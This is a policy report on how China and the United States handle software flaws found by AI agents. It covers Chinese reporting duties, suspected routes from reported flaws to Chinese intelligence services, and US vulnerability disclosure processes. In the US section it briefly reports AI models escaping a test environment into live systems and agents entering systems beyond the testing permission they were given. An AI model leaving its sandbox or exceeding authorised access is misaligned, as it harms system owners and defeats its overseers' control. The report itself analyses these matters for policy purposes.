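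Scott and colleagues point out that the rules also don't make clear whether "maker" includes researchers whom a maker employs or funds, or multinational companies with offices in China. They suspect that the vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets officials decide later whom to punish.

Read literally, the rules treat an AI developer that scans other companies' code as a finder. It must obey the restrictions in Article 9, but it doesn't have to report what it finds. It could acquire more duties in at least two ways.

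The more common case is probably shared code. Almost every AI company builds its products from other people's software, much of it open-source. If Z.ai's model finds a flaw in a library that Z.ai also uses in its own app, the app has a flaw too, and Z.ai has to report it as the app's maker. A developer that scans the most popular open-source projects will often be in this position.

Article 10 requires anyone who sets up a platform for collecting flaws from outsiders to register it with MIIT. A company that sells a flaw-finding agent and keeps a central record of what its customers' agents find might be running such a platform, though the drafters in 2021 were presumably thinking of bounty websites.

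### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test of the rules came in November 2021, less than three months after they took effect, when Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity. Attackers could exploit the flaw very easily, in some cases by typing a message into the chat of a Minecraft server. By some estimates, a tenth of digital systems were vulnerable.

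On 24 November Chen reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit whose volunteers maintain Log4j. By 9 December he had written again to warn that people were discussing it online. Most security specialists would call this good practice. Later that month, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing cyber-threat information, apparently because the company had not told the ministry about the flaw promptly.

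Cary and Del Rosso cite this case when they write that researchers "seem" to have a duty to report flaws in other companies' code. The case is weak evidence of such a duty because it has two other good explanations.

One explanation is that Alibaba Cloud was covered as a maker of products. If its own products contained Log4j, which is likely for such a common component, Article 7 required it to tell Apache immediately and MIIT within two days. It told Apache but evidently missed the MIIT deadline, which would have been about 26 November. On this reading, the punishment is consistent with the text of the rules, and a researcher with no product would still be free not to report a flaw to anyone.

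The other explanation is that MIIT was enforcing a contract. Alibaba Cloud was a partner in the ministry's information-sharing platform, and the partnership may have had its own reporting terms. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that this was the more likely basis, and they found support in the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. The punishment, suspension from the partnership, also fits this explanation. A maker that breaks the reporting rule can expect a warning and then a fine, and Duan and Xie don't list suspension from a partnership among the penalties.

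The contract explanation seems more likely, but the public record isn't enough to be sure. Alibaba was also in wider trouble with the government, which had fined it $2.8 billion in an antitrust case that April, so MIIT may have treated it more harshly than it would have treated another firm.

The legal basis may not matter much to other companies. They saw MIIT punish one of China's largest technology firms after its researcher told the right people about a flaw but didn't tell the ministry. A cautious company would conclude that it should report every flaw to MIIT, even when Article 10 makes reporting voluntary.

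To see whether the rules had discouraged Chinese researchers from reporting flaws abroad, Scott and colleagues counted how often companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Red Hat credited researchers from each country before and after the rules began. They found some effects, but these were smaller and less consistent than they had expected. Their report came out only a year after the rules took effect, so it could have missed a slow decline.

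### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016, a more general statute, sets the fines for breaking the 2021 rules. The national legislature amended it on 28 October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

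Under the new Article 20, the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, along with the training data and computing power they need. The state also undertakes to improve ethical norms and strengthen its monitoring of AI risks. The article's second paragraph adds support for using AI to protect networks. Some legislators, local authorities and members of the public had asked for the law to respond to AI's rapid development, according to the committee report reprinted in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

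Article 20 binds nobody in practice. It sets no budget or deadline and gives companies no specific task. None of the law's penalty clauses refers to it, so a company can't be fined for failing to use AI in its defences. A company would also have little legal basis for demanding computing power from the state. The article mainly guides ministries and local governments on what to favour when they hand out money and permits. That can matter a great deal in China, but the effect comes from the money, and Article 20 is only a rough indication of where it will go.

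Article 20 also does not exempt AI from the older rules. Article 24 carries over an existing duty for makers to repair flaws, inform users and report to the authorities "in accordance with regulations". The 2021 rules set the two-day deadline. Article 28, another older provision, requires anyone who publishes information about flaws or attacks to follow national regulations, including the limits on publishing. A firm that uses an AI agent to find a flaw, as Article 20 encourages, still can't publish the flaw before the maker offers a repair.

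The fines for breaking these older provisions have gone up. The table compares the maximum fines for organisations, as Duan and Xie listed them in 2021, with those in the amended law, using CSET's exchange rate of 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Conduct | Maximum in 2021 | Maximum since January 2026 | Maximum if the consequences are exceptionally severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maker fails to repair or report a flaw | 500,000 yuan ($74,000) | 500,000 yuan ($74,000) | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) |
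| Someone publishes a flaw in breach of the rules | 100,000 yuan ($15,000) | 1 million yuan ($147,000) | 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) |
| A finder who is not the maker keeps quiet | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

The top fines, up to 10 million yuan, are for disasters such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Article 62 applies the same scale of fines to makers that fail to repair or report flaws, although the Library of Congress' summary *China* (2026) links the maximum to operators of critical infrastructure. For an ordinary failure to report, the authorities first warn the maker and order it to correct the failure. They fine the maker only if it refuses or if harm follows.

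Even $1.5 million is small for a company of Alibaba's size. Managers may worry more about their personal fines, which now go up to 1 million yuan, and about losing the ministry's goodwill. The tenfold rise in the ordinary fine for improper publication matters more to small security firms. They can avoid it by publishing nothing, and the law does not punish them for silence.

The amendment also extends the law's reach abroad. The old version covered people overseas who attacked China's critical infrastructure and caused grave consequences. Article 77 now covers any overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, and if the consequences are severe, the authorities may freeze the assets of those responsible. A broad but strained reading could include a foreign researcher who publishes an exploit for software that Chinese hospitals use, though a freeze would have little effect on a researcher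 with no assets in China.

The amendment did not change the two-day deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, an entry in a database of technology rules, records no change to the 2021 rules since they took effect, and Chambers and Partners also treat the deadline as current.

### The draft cybercrime law

A larger change may be coming. On 31 January 2026, the Ministry of Public Security published a draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law. The draft has 68 articles and was open for public comment until 2 March, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment* (2026). Most of it concerns matters such as telecoms fraud, online anonymity and tools for getting round censorship, but two articles concern the search for flaws.

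*New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026) describes both what Chinese law demands of people who find flaws and what it encourages. Article 25 covers penetration tests, in which a tester attacks a live system to see whether it can be broken into. The strictest rules apply to systems at level three or above on China's five-level scale of importance. At level three, a successful attack would seriously threaten social order or pose some threat to national security. To test these systems, a tester would need approval from the provincial cyberspace or police authorities, or authorisation from the industry's regulator or the network's operator. Even an authorised tester would have to notify the police five working days before starting.

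The need for authorisation is not very unusual, since the main American anti-hacking statute requires it too. Requiring advance notice to the police is more unusual, and it is poorly suited to testing with AI. A company might reasonably want an AI agent to attack its systems every night. If each test needs its own notice, the company has to wait a week to try an attack that a real attacker could launch immediately. The burden would be much lighter if the police accepted one notice for a year of tests.

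Article 24 restricts the unauthorised discovery, collection and publication of flaws in products. It could matter more to AI developers than Article 25, because it might apply to an agent that reads source code on the developer's own machines without accessing anyone else's network. Its effect would depend largely on what counts as authorisation. Little would change if complying with the 2021 rules is enough, but if finders need a permit, China would be restricting the search for flaws, which the 2021 rules leave largely unrestricted.

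Nie expects the two articles together to give the state first access to newly discovered flaws, and describes this as nationalising their discovery. The provisions he describes don't go that far. A notice sent to the police five days before a test identifies the tester and the system, but can't include what the tester will find. The police could demand the results afterwards, and would know from the notice whom to ask, but the state would still depend on the 2021 rules or on informal pressure to get the flaws themselves.

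The draft is not yet binding. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page on a site that follows China's legislature, listed the law in February 2026 as planned but not yet enacted. It was a backup item in each of the legislature's annual plans from 2021 to 2025. Nie thinks the law will probably be enacted by late 2027 and that pressure from China's economic ministries may soften some of the details.

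### Contests and grants

China's government encouraged automated flaw-finding well before Article 20. In 2017 it launched a series of contests for software that could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. Cary (2021) studied these contests in *Robot Hacking Games* and concluded that the technology would serve both attack and defence. With a fully developed system, defenders could patch flaws as fast as they found them.

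Cary and Del Rosso report that the chief executive of Qihoo 360 called this technology an "assassin's mace", a Chinese expression for a weapon that lets a weaker side overcome a stronger one. The contests show that the government wanted machines that could find flaws, years before anyone had a good one. They deserve little of the credit for the flaws that 360's AI agents now find, since the language models behind such agents barely existed in 2017.

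The United States has used prizes for the same purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software.

MIIT also funds the search for flaws more directly, through research grants that it presents as a way to improve product security standards.

The state has encouraged researchers to find flaws but has limited taking the results abroad. Chinese researchers had been winning large prizes at foreign hacking competitions for breaking into widely used products, whose makers could then repair the flaws. In 2017, the year the automated contests began, the Ministry of Public Security stopped the researchers from travelling to these competitions. The same year, the head of Qihoo 360 said that flaws were strategic resources and "should stay in China". The 2021 rules are milder, because they let a Chinese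 finder report a flaw to a foreign maker.

### A flaw found on Monday

Suppose that on Monday morning an AI agent at a Chinese security firm finds a serious flaw in an American company's database software. The agent worked on a copy on the firm's own machines, and an engineer confirmed the flaw that day. What the firm must do by Wednesday depends on whether its own products contain the flawed code.

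| Action | The firm's products do not contain the code | The firm's products contain the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the American maker | May, and the state encourages it | Must, immediately |
| Report to MIIT | May, and the state encourages it | Must, by Wednesday |
| Guard the finding against leaks | Must | Must |
| Repair its own products and warn users | Does not apply | Must, promptly |
| Publish the flaw before a repair exists | Must not | Must not |
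| Publish a working exploit | Must not, on the usual reading | Must not, on the usual reading |
| Tell any other foreign company or agency | Must not | Must not |

If the American company releases a patch on Tuesday, the firm may publish the flaw on Wednesday, provided it also tells users how to protect themselves and no major national event is under way.

A firm whose products don't contain the code is free to tell only the American company. But after what happened to Alibaba Cloud, the firm's lawyers would probably advise it to tell MIIT by Wednesday anyway, especially if it is a partner in one of the ministry's programmes or hopes for a grant.

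If the American company sells the database in China and learns of the flaw on Tuesday, Article 7 arguably requires it to report the flaw to MIIT by Thursday, although it's unclear how the rules apply to foreign makers.

The draft cybercrime law would matter if the agent had found the flaw by attacking a live system, such as a Chinese power company's level-three network. The firm would then have needed authorisation and would have had to notify the police at least a week before starting.

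## Do China's reporting rules supply its intelligence services?

China's reporting rules probably do supply its intelligence services, but the public evidence is much better for the early stages of this process than for the later ones. The best-documented route to the intelligence services predates the 2021 rules and doesn't depend on them.

The usual argument has five steps:

1. A maker reports a flaw to MIIT, the industry ministry.
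2. MIIT shares the report with other government bodies.
3. The report reaches the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.
4. The MSS or one of its contractors builds an exploit.
5. Hackers use the exploit on targets that have not yet installed a patch.

Cary and Del Rosso traced much of this path through public Chinese documents, such as the charters and membership lists of government vulnerability databases, procurement records and a handbook for companies that supply the MSS. They could see little of MIIT's platform, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number, and only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Beijing time.

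### From MIIT to the MSS

Some manufacturers report to MIIT. Its database for industrial control systems lists the companies that report flaws in their own products, including a few foreign ones.

MIIT must share these reports with the national computer emergency centre, which runs an older flaw database, CNVD. The centre sends CNVD data to organisations that are expected to build it into their security services. Cary and Del Rosso found that the recipients include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

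So an MSS office has access to a database that should contain MIIT's reports. The documents don't show that any particular report reached that office, or how long that would take.

One of Cary and Del Rosso's own findings casts doubt on this route. CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. They conclude that MIIT probably isn't telling the makers about such flaws, because otherwise the makers would have patched them and CNVD would then have published them. This fits the experience of one foreign company, which reported flaws in its own products to the platform but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them, and saw a sharp fall in reports from China.

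But CNVD would also publish little if MIIT were withholding reports from the emergency centre. This is possible, because Cary and Del Rosso see signs of a dispute over authority between the agencies. In that case, the MSS office wouldn't be getting the reports through CNVD either.

MIIT's platform may also help defenders. If Chinese security firms can see the reports, they can write rules that detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso couldn't confirm that the firms have this access.

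### The MSS's own database

The MSS has a more direct source. It runs a separate, similarly named database, CNNVD, and recruits security companies as partners. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 people to research flaws and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. The number of partners grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023.

Cary and Del Rosso used the minimum for each tier to calculate that the membership terms require partners to give the MSS at least 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. Outsiders can't check what the partners actually deliver, because CNNVD doesn't credit them for the flaws they report.

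Through this route, the Ministry of State Security (MSS) learns of software flaws directly from the companies that find them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is not involved, so repealing the 2021 reporting rules would not close this route.

There is also some evidence that the MSS has used what it received. CNNVD usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart. *China's Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* (Moriuchi and Ladd, 2017), an analysis for the security firm Recorded Future, examined the exceptions and suggested that the MSS had delayed publishing some of the most dangerous flaws while its hacking teams used them. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the MSS then wiped the historical data from CNNVD's website. The deletion looks suspicious, but an agency might also delete such data simply to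 stop outsiders from studying it.

### From a report to an attack

Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations that equip hackers would be negligent not to use the vulnerability reports they can see, and that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates flaws from its partners for offensive use. These are reasonable guesses about how intelligence services behave, but Cary and Del Rosso don't trace any single flaw from a government database to an attack.

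Others have repeated the guess as fact. The Record wrote that the paper "makes clear" that China shares the reports with state-sponsored hackers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission stated without qualification that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says only that the rules, together with contests, incentives and contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

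The best evidence of flaws moving from researchers to hackers comes from hacking contests. After China stopped its researchers from competing abroad, it set up the Tianfu Cup in Chengdu in 2018. Attackers later used an iPhone exploit from that contest against Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in western China. In *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*, Uren (2024) counts only one other known case of attackers using a flaw soon after its finder showed it at a contest or conference. That attack targeted pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong.

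A 2024 leak exposed the chat logs of i-SOON, a Chinese company that spied on foreign governments under contract. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) uses the logs to describe how flaws from the Tianfu Cup reach contractors. Security agencies collect the flaws and pass them to provincial branches, which hand them to the contractors. None of these steps requires the 2021 rules. The logs record what i-SOON's staff believed, but as a contractor i-SOON was in a good position to know.

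Counts of attacks are consistent with the claim that the reporting rules supply China's intelligence services, but they don't prove it. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, and it named the rules as a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) saw this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". But the rules had been in force for less than a year, and a count of zero-days doesn't show where the hackers got them. Chinese agencies also find flaws themselves and buy them, as other countries' agencies do.

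A successful attack reveals little about where the attackers got the flaw they used, as the Fortinet case shows. Dutch military intelligence found that a Chinese state group had known about a flaw in Fortinet's security devices at least two months before Fortinet announced it. The group infected 14,000 devices in that time. It might have received the flaw from a Chinese database, bought it or found it on its own.

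The rules may also give the state less time to exploit a flaw than they seem to. Cary and Del Rosso cite data from the security firm Mandiant showing that in 2018–2019 makers took only about nine days to patch a flaw after someone reported it. If a maker used its full two days to notify MIIT, the state would have about a week before the patch for MIIT to share the report and for someone to build an exploit. After the patch comes out, the state can still attack anyone who hasn't installed it, but other attackers can too.

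### The SharePoint attacks

In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed at least some of the attacks on two groups with links to China. Some suspected a leak from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which tells security companies about flaws before the public learns of them, so that the companies can prepare defences. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program.

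A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the main flaw at a contest in Berlin that May and reported it to Microsoft. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*, attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP partners received the details. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but hackers found a way round it, ProPublica reported.

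The timing fits a leak from a partner better than a report made under the 2021 rules. A report is unlikely to pass through MIIT, the emergency centre and an MSS office and lead to an attack within hours. The rules also don't clearly require a security firm to report a flaw in SharePoint, since the firm doesn't make SharePoint.

A partner could have had other reasons to pass the details on. Qi An Xin, one of China's leading security firms, was a MAPP partner, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025). Benincasa lists it as a top-tier supplier to the MSS's database, so it had a yearly quota of flaws to fill. This shows a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that Qi An Xin leaked anything. Benincasa and Cary, writing in Natto Thoughts, a newsletter about Chinese hacking, described Chinese partners as caught between Microsoft's confidentiality terms and policies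 at home that encourage or require them to report flaws.

The attacks might not have involved a leak. Everyone knew from the Berlin contest in May that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a skilled team could have looked for it. The attacks may also have begun before 7 July, which is only the earliest date Microsoft could see them. Once the first patch was out, hackers could study it to find a way around it.

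Microsoft's spokesman, David Cuddy, said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the details of the suspected leak and called cybersecurity a common challenge that countries should address through dialogue and cooperation. Its statement neither admits nor specifically denies that the state uses reported flaws.

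Microsoft had suspended a Chinese partner in 2012 for breaking the confidentiality agreement, and it reportedly suspected another over the 2021 attacks on its Exchange email software, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. This time, Microsoft limited early access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). So some Chinese defenders have lost their early warnings because of China's rules, whether or not the rules had anything to do with the attacks.

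### Do Chinese researchers still tell foreign makers?

A flaw is much more useful to a spy if the product's maker never hears about it. If the 2021 rules had made Chinese researchers stop reporting flaws to foreign companies, the state would have gained a supply of flaws that nobody was about to patch.

Scott and colleagues looked for such a drop in about 24,000 public records of flaws from Apple, Microsoft, Red Hat, VMware and F5. They checked three dates: July 2020, when a draft of the reporting duty became public; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

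They found that the number of Microsoft flaws credited to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed near that level. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they used a statistical model based on the earlier Chinese figures and on credits to everyone else, which predicted an average of 27 Chinese credits a month. The actual average was 11, or 61% lower, with a 95% interval of 37% to 86%.

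The drop was too large to be chance, but the 2021 rules probably didn't cause it. On 5 June 2020 the US Commerce Department put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies. Qihoo 360 earned 691 of the 1,090 credits Microsoft gave Chinese organisations for reporting flaws before July 2020, but only 11 credits afterwards. The number of flaws with no credited organisation rose at the same time, so Microsoft may have kept receiving some of the firm's reports without crediting it.

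The other companies' records don't suggest that the rules caused a fall in Chinese credits either. Apple and VMware showed no significant change in these credits. Red Hat's fell in April 2017, long before the first draft of the rules, and F5 had none to begin with. The model was fairly crude, using one predictor when its developers recommend at least five, but a better model would still have to separate the effect of the rules from that of the American sanction.

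Benincasa's data cover a later period and show no general fall in reports. Chinese researchers sent Microsoft an average of 18 reports a month in 2017–2020 and 22 a month in 2021–2023. Google's Android programme received about 19 a month throughout. Reports to Apple rose from 6 to 11 a month, though the Apple data end in January 2022. Benincasa's Microsoft average for the later years is about twice that of Scott and colleagues, perhaps because they did not assign individual researchers to countries.

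Benincasa concludes that Chinese researchers probably report flaws in Western products to both their government and the maker. The state gets a head start on these flaws, but the maker can still repair them.

Neither study can count the flaws that researchers give only to the government. One hint that such flaws exist comes from Pwn2Own, a foreign contest that Chinese teams used to dominate. In 2022 and 2023, with those teams gone, nobody there tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel. Benincasa thinks it highly likely that China's security agencies now evaluate the flaws such teams would have shown.

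### What AI changes

Until recently, the system depended on a small number of highly skilled researchers. Chinese researchers reported 27% of the flaws disclosed to Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023, but Benincasa found that a few individuals were responsible for much of this. Yuki Chen reported 68% of the flaws that one Qihoo 360 team sent to Microsoft. When he moved to a new company, Cyber Kunlun, in 2020, his old team's reports fell sharply, and he then produced 62% of Cyber Kunlun's reports.

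A state that depends on researchers like Chen needs them to keep cooperating. Some have refused work they thought was wrong. The well-known hacker He Qidan reportedly lost his job at the shopping company Pinduoduo because he wouldn't take part in illegal activities. An AI system can find software flaws for any employer that can run it, so it matters less if one researcher objects or changes jobs.

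AI also weakens China's presumed advantage in the number of people it has to search for software flaws. In July 2025 Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council told a Lawfare podcast that the search was highly manual, which favoured the country with more people to do it. If agents do most of the searching, the number of researchers matters less and the quality of the models matters more, which currently favours the United States.

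The most obvious change is in the number of flaws. Qihoo 360 claims a total of 3,432, already more than the 1,955 that all 151 MSS partners together must supply in a year. Other Chinese firms are building similar systems. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one in which several AI agents search for flaws and practise attacks.

MIIT's ability to sort through reported flaws was in doubt even before AI agents. But in 2019, one of the bodies that oversee its platform hired a company to build a system that checks and scores flaws automatically. Current AI models could do that work much better.

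A backlog of reports would probably hurt China's defenders more than its spies. To protect Chinese networks, MIIT has to send every serious flaw to the product's maker and make sure it gets fixed, but an intelligence service can search the reports for a few flaws in products its targets use and ignore the rest.

Turning a reported flaw into an exploit used to take an expert, but AI models can now do much of that work. Makers who receive thousands of reports may also take longer than nine days to repair each flaw, which would lengthen the state's head start.

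So far, the public evidence of Chinese spies using AI concerns other parts of their work. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, the programs that hackers leave on a machine after breaking in.

Better AI will also make leaks harder to prove. If many models search the same code, two of them will often find the same flaw within weeks of each other. An attack that closely follows a report will become weaker evidence of a leak, because the attacker's own model may have found the flaw.

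### Does the channel matter more than the model?

Benincasa thinks that where the flaws 360 finds end up may matter more than whether its system matches Anthropic's Mythos. He told Insurance Journal (2026) that China's control over its security industry could give its AI "greater operational impact" because improvements in finding flaws "can translate more directly into offensive use". SecurityWeek reported that he believes this gives China an advantage over democratic countries.

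Benincasa is probably right that 360's findings reach the state. His reason is weaker. He says the law forces researchers to report whatever they find, but the 2021 rules don't require 360 to report a flaw in someone else's product. However, 360 is a top-tier partner of the Ministry of State Security's database, and Benincasa's own research describes the company's relationship with the government as very close. Even without a reporting law, 360 would very likely pass on many of the flaws it finds.

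The law should make more difference to companies that are less eager to help. Tencent and Ant Group are also top-tier partners, but Benincasa describes their relations with Beijing as more strained. Without the law, they might supply their 35 flaws a year and withhold the rest. The reporting duty removes that choice for flaws in their own products, and companies of their size make a lot of software.

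The quality of the model still matters, because a flaw loses most of its value once the maker has patched it. Suppose American defenders search Windows with a model six months ahead of 360's. They will find many of the same flaws first. If Microsoft patches them quickly, the list 360 sends the MSS will be largely out of date, but it will be very useful if Microsoft is still working through the backlog six months later.

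The Office flaw that 360 advertised in the spring, for example, has an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, so Microsoft knows about it. Any use the MSS could make of the flaw depended on how long the ministry had it before Microsoft's customers installed a patch, and neither 360 nor the government has published those dates.

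## What happens in the United States to a flaw that AI finds?

An American company whose AI agent finds a serious flaw in another firm's software has no general duty to tell the US government. It can tell the software's maker or keep quiet. If the National Security Agency (NSA) finds such a flaw, a committee of government departments normally has to agree before the NSA may keep it secret.

### The legal risk of searching

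A private finder's main legal risk comes from the search itself. The anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (section 1030), covers both access without authorisation and access beyond what the owner has allowed. Using an AI agent to break into a live website without permission probably violates it, even if the operator plans to report everything to the site's owner.

Many companies publish rules that give outsiders permission to test their systems. The permission usually covers only certain systems, and an AI agent may go into others. In July, for example, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face. The statute punishes intentional access, so it is hard to apply when an agent enters a system its operator never meant it to enter. It's unclear how courts would treat an operator who knew that this was likely.

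Since May 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy that its prosecutors should not use this statute against people who look for flaws in good faith. To qualify, researchers must test in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make products or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet about it doesn't qualify.

*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes several ways the policy is weaker than a statute. Researchers can't enforce it in court. It doesn't stop the owner of a computer from suing, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under their own computer-crime laws. Any administration can revise it, and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a researcher who relied on the policy in 2026 could in principle face charges under a stricter one in 2029.

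### State AI laws

State AI laws could affect researchers indirectly. In August, Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviewed ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They regulate large AI developers, which must, for example, publish a safety framework and report incidents. The ten bills neither create an offence for researchers nor protect those who use an AI model for authorised testing.

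Disclose.io worries that the bills give developers a new reason to refuse such researchers. Michigan's bill would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which doesn't distinguish an attacker from a tester with the owner's signed permission. California's law and several like it cover only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A tester who directs the model step by step is clearly outside that definition, but one who leaves an agent running overnight may not be. Connecticut avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation.

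These laws concern disasters. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary security test would approach. But developers have to limit the abilities that could lead to a disaster before one happens, and their filters may then block security testers as well. Disclose.io presents this as an inference. It is plausible but hard to check, because developers were already refusing many hacking requests before any of the bills existed.

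### Telling the government is optional

None of these laws specifies where to report a flaw. Executive Order 14409 doesn't either, as Disclose.io's newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) pointed out in June. The order sets up a way to assess what AI models can do but no route for disclosing the flaws they find. Its early-access window gives advance notice to the government rather than to the people who repair software.

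Companies must report some cyber incidents. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), distinguishes these from flaws. An incident report concerns a break-in, so a developer that finds a flaw before anyone has used it generally does not have to report it.

The government can't count on private finders to report flaws to it. A finder can report a flaw directly to the software's maker, as Theori did with Copy Fail, and officials may learn of it only when the public does.

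### When an agency finds the flaw

Government agencies have less freedom. Since about 2010, they have used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide what to do with zero-days. "Equities" are the competing interests of different departments. In November 2017, the Trump administration became the first to publish the rules, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Welcome Cyber Disclosure*.

An agency that obtains a new flaw that isn't publicly known has to submit it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies then have five working days to say whether they have a stake in it. If they can't agree on what to do, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten bodies:

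- the departments of Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy
- the Central Intelligence Agency
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the White House's budget office

If the government decides to disclose the flaw, it should normally tell the maker within seven working days. It has to review the flaw again every year if it keeps it secret.

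The board considers four kinds of interest. For defence, it asks how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether users would install a patch. It weighs this against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations, and whether agencies could get the same results another way. The other two interests are the effects on American companies and on foreign relations if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. The published rules say that disclosure is in the national interest in the vast majority of cases, but they give no formula for weighing the interests.

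This process has exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private sellers, and for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. The first exception can be broad in practice. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open a terrorist's iPhone, then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. An agency could do the same with AI by paying a contractor for access to the agency's targets and letting the contractor keep the technical details of the flaws.

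The government has published few figures on how many flaws it discloses. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review and affected products made or used in the United States. The first public annual figures show that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that agencies had kept secret after an earlier review, so the yearly re-review sometimes changes the outcome. The number of flaws the government kept is secret. Even a high disclosure rate is a poor measure of risk, since an agency could disclose nine minor flaws and keep the one that gives access to every Windows machine.

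Critics have wanted firmer rules for years. The think tank Third Way, in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, called for more transparency and accountability. Willcockson, in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, proposed writing the process into law and making disclosure the default. The process is currently an executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress, as an administration can with the 2022 policy on researchers.

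### Should agencies still keep secret flaws?

In September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the United States should move beyond the VEP because AI is about to find a very large number of flaws. Daniel ran the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

The most obvious problem is volume. OpenAI's October run produced 948 working Linux exploits in about 30 hours. If the NSA did the same, it would have to send ten departments and agencies 24 times as many flaws as the government disclosed in all of 2023. Officials could discuss a few dozen flaws individually, but with thousands they would in practice have to sort them by general rules or let software do it.

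AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. If outsiders find 5% of an agency's remaining secret flaws each year, 77% are still secret after five years. If better models raise the yearly rate to 50%, only 3% are still secret after five years. The agency usually can't tell when a rival has found one of its flaws.

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) expects widespread flaws, rather than stealthy intrusions, to drive incidents again. He recalls January 2003, when a worm called SQL Slammer spread so fast that the investment bank he worked with cut off its internet access for a week while it patched. If he is right, an unpatched flaw endangers everyone who runs the product, and one agency's secret access is worth less by comparison.

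There is still a reasonable case for keeping some flaws secret. Spying on foreign governments and disrupting hostile hackers often requires a way into their machines, and disclosing a flaw gives those targets the patch too. Even if Linux has many flaws, the particular phone or industrial controller an agency needs to enter may have few. And if a product contains hundreds of similar flaws, disclosing one does little to protect its users, because an attacker can find another.

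That last argument gets weaker as defenders use AI to find and repair flaws in bulk. The flaws most worth keeping secret are hard to find and sit in products that few Americans use. An agency could partly test how hard a flaw is to find by running a publicly available model on the same code. If the model finds the flaw for $1,000, a foreign service can find it too, and the case for keeping it secret is weak.

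### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle is a government clearinghouse meant to handle the large number of flaws coming from the private sector. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form it within 30 days, and the White House (2026) announced it on 14 July. The Treasury runs it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon).

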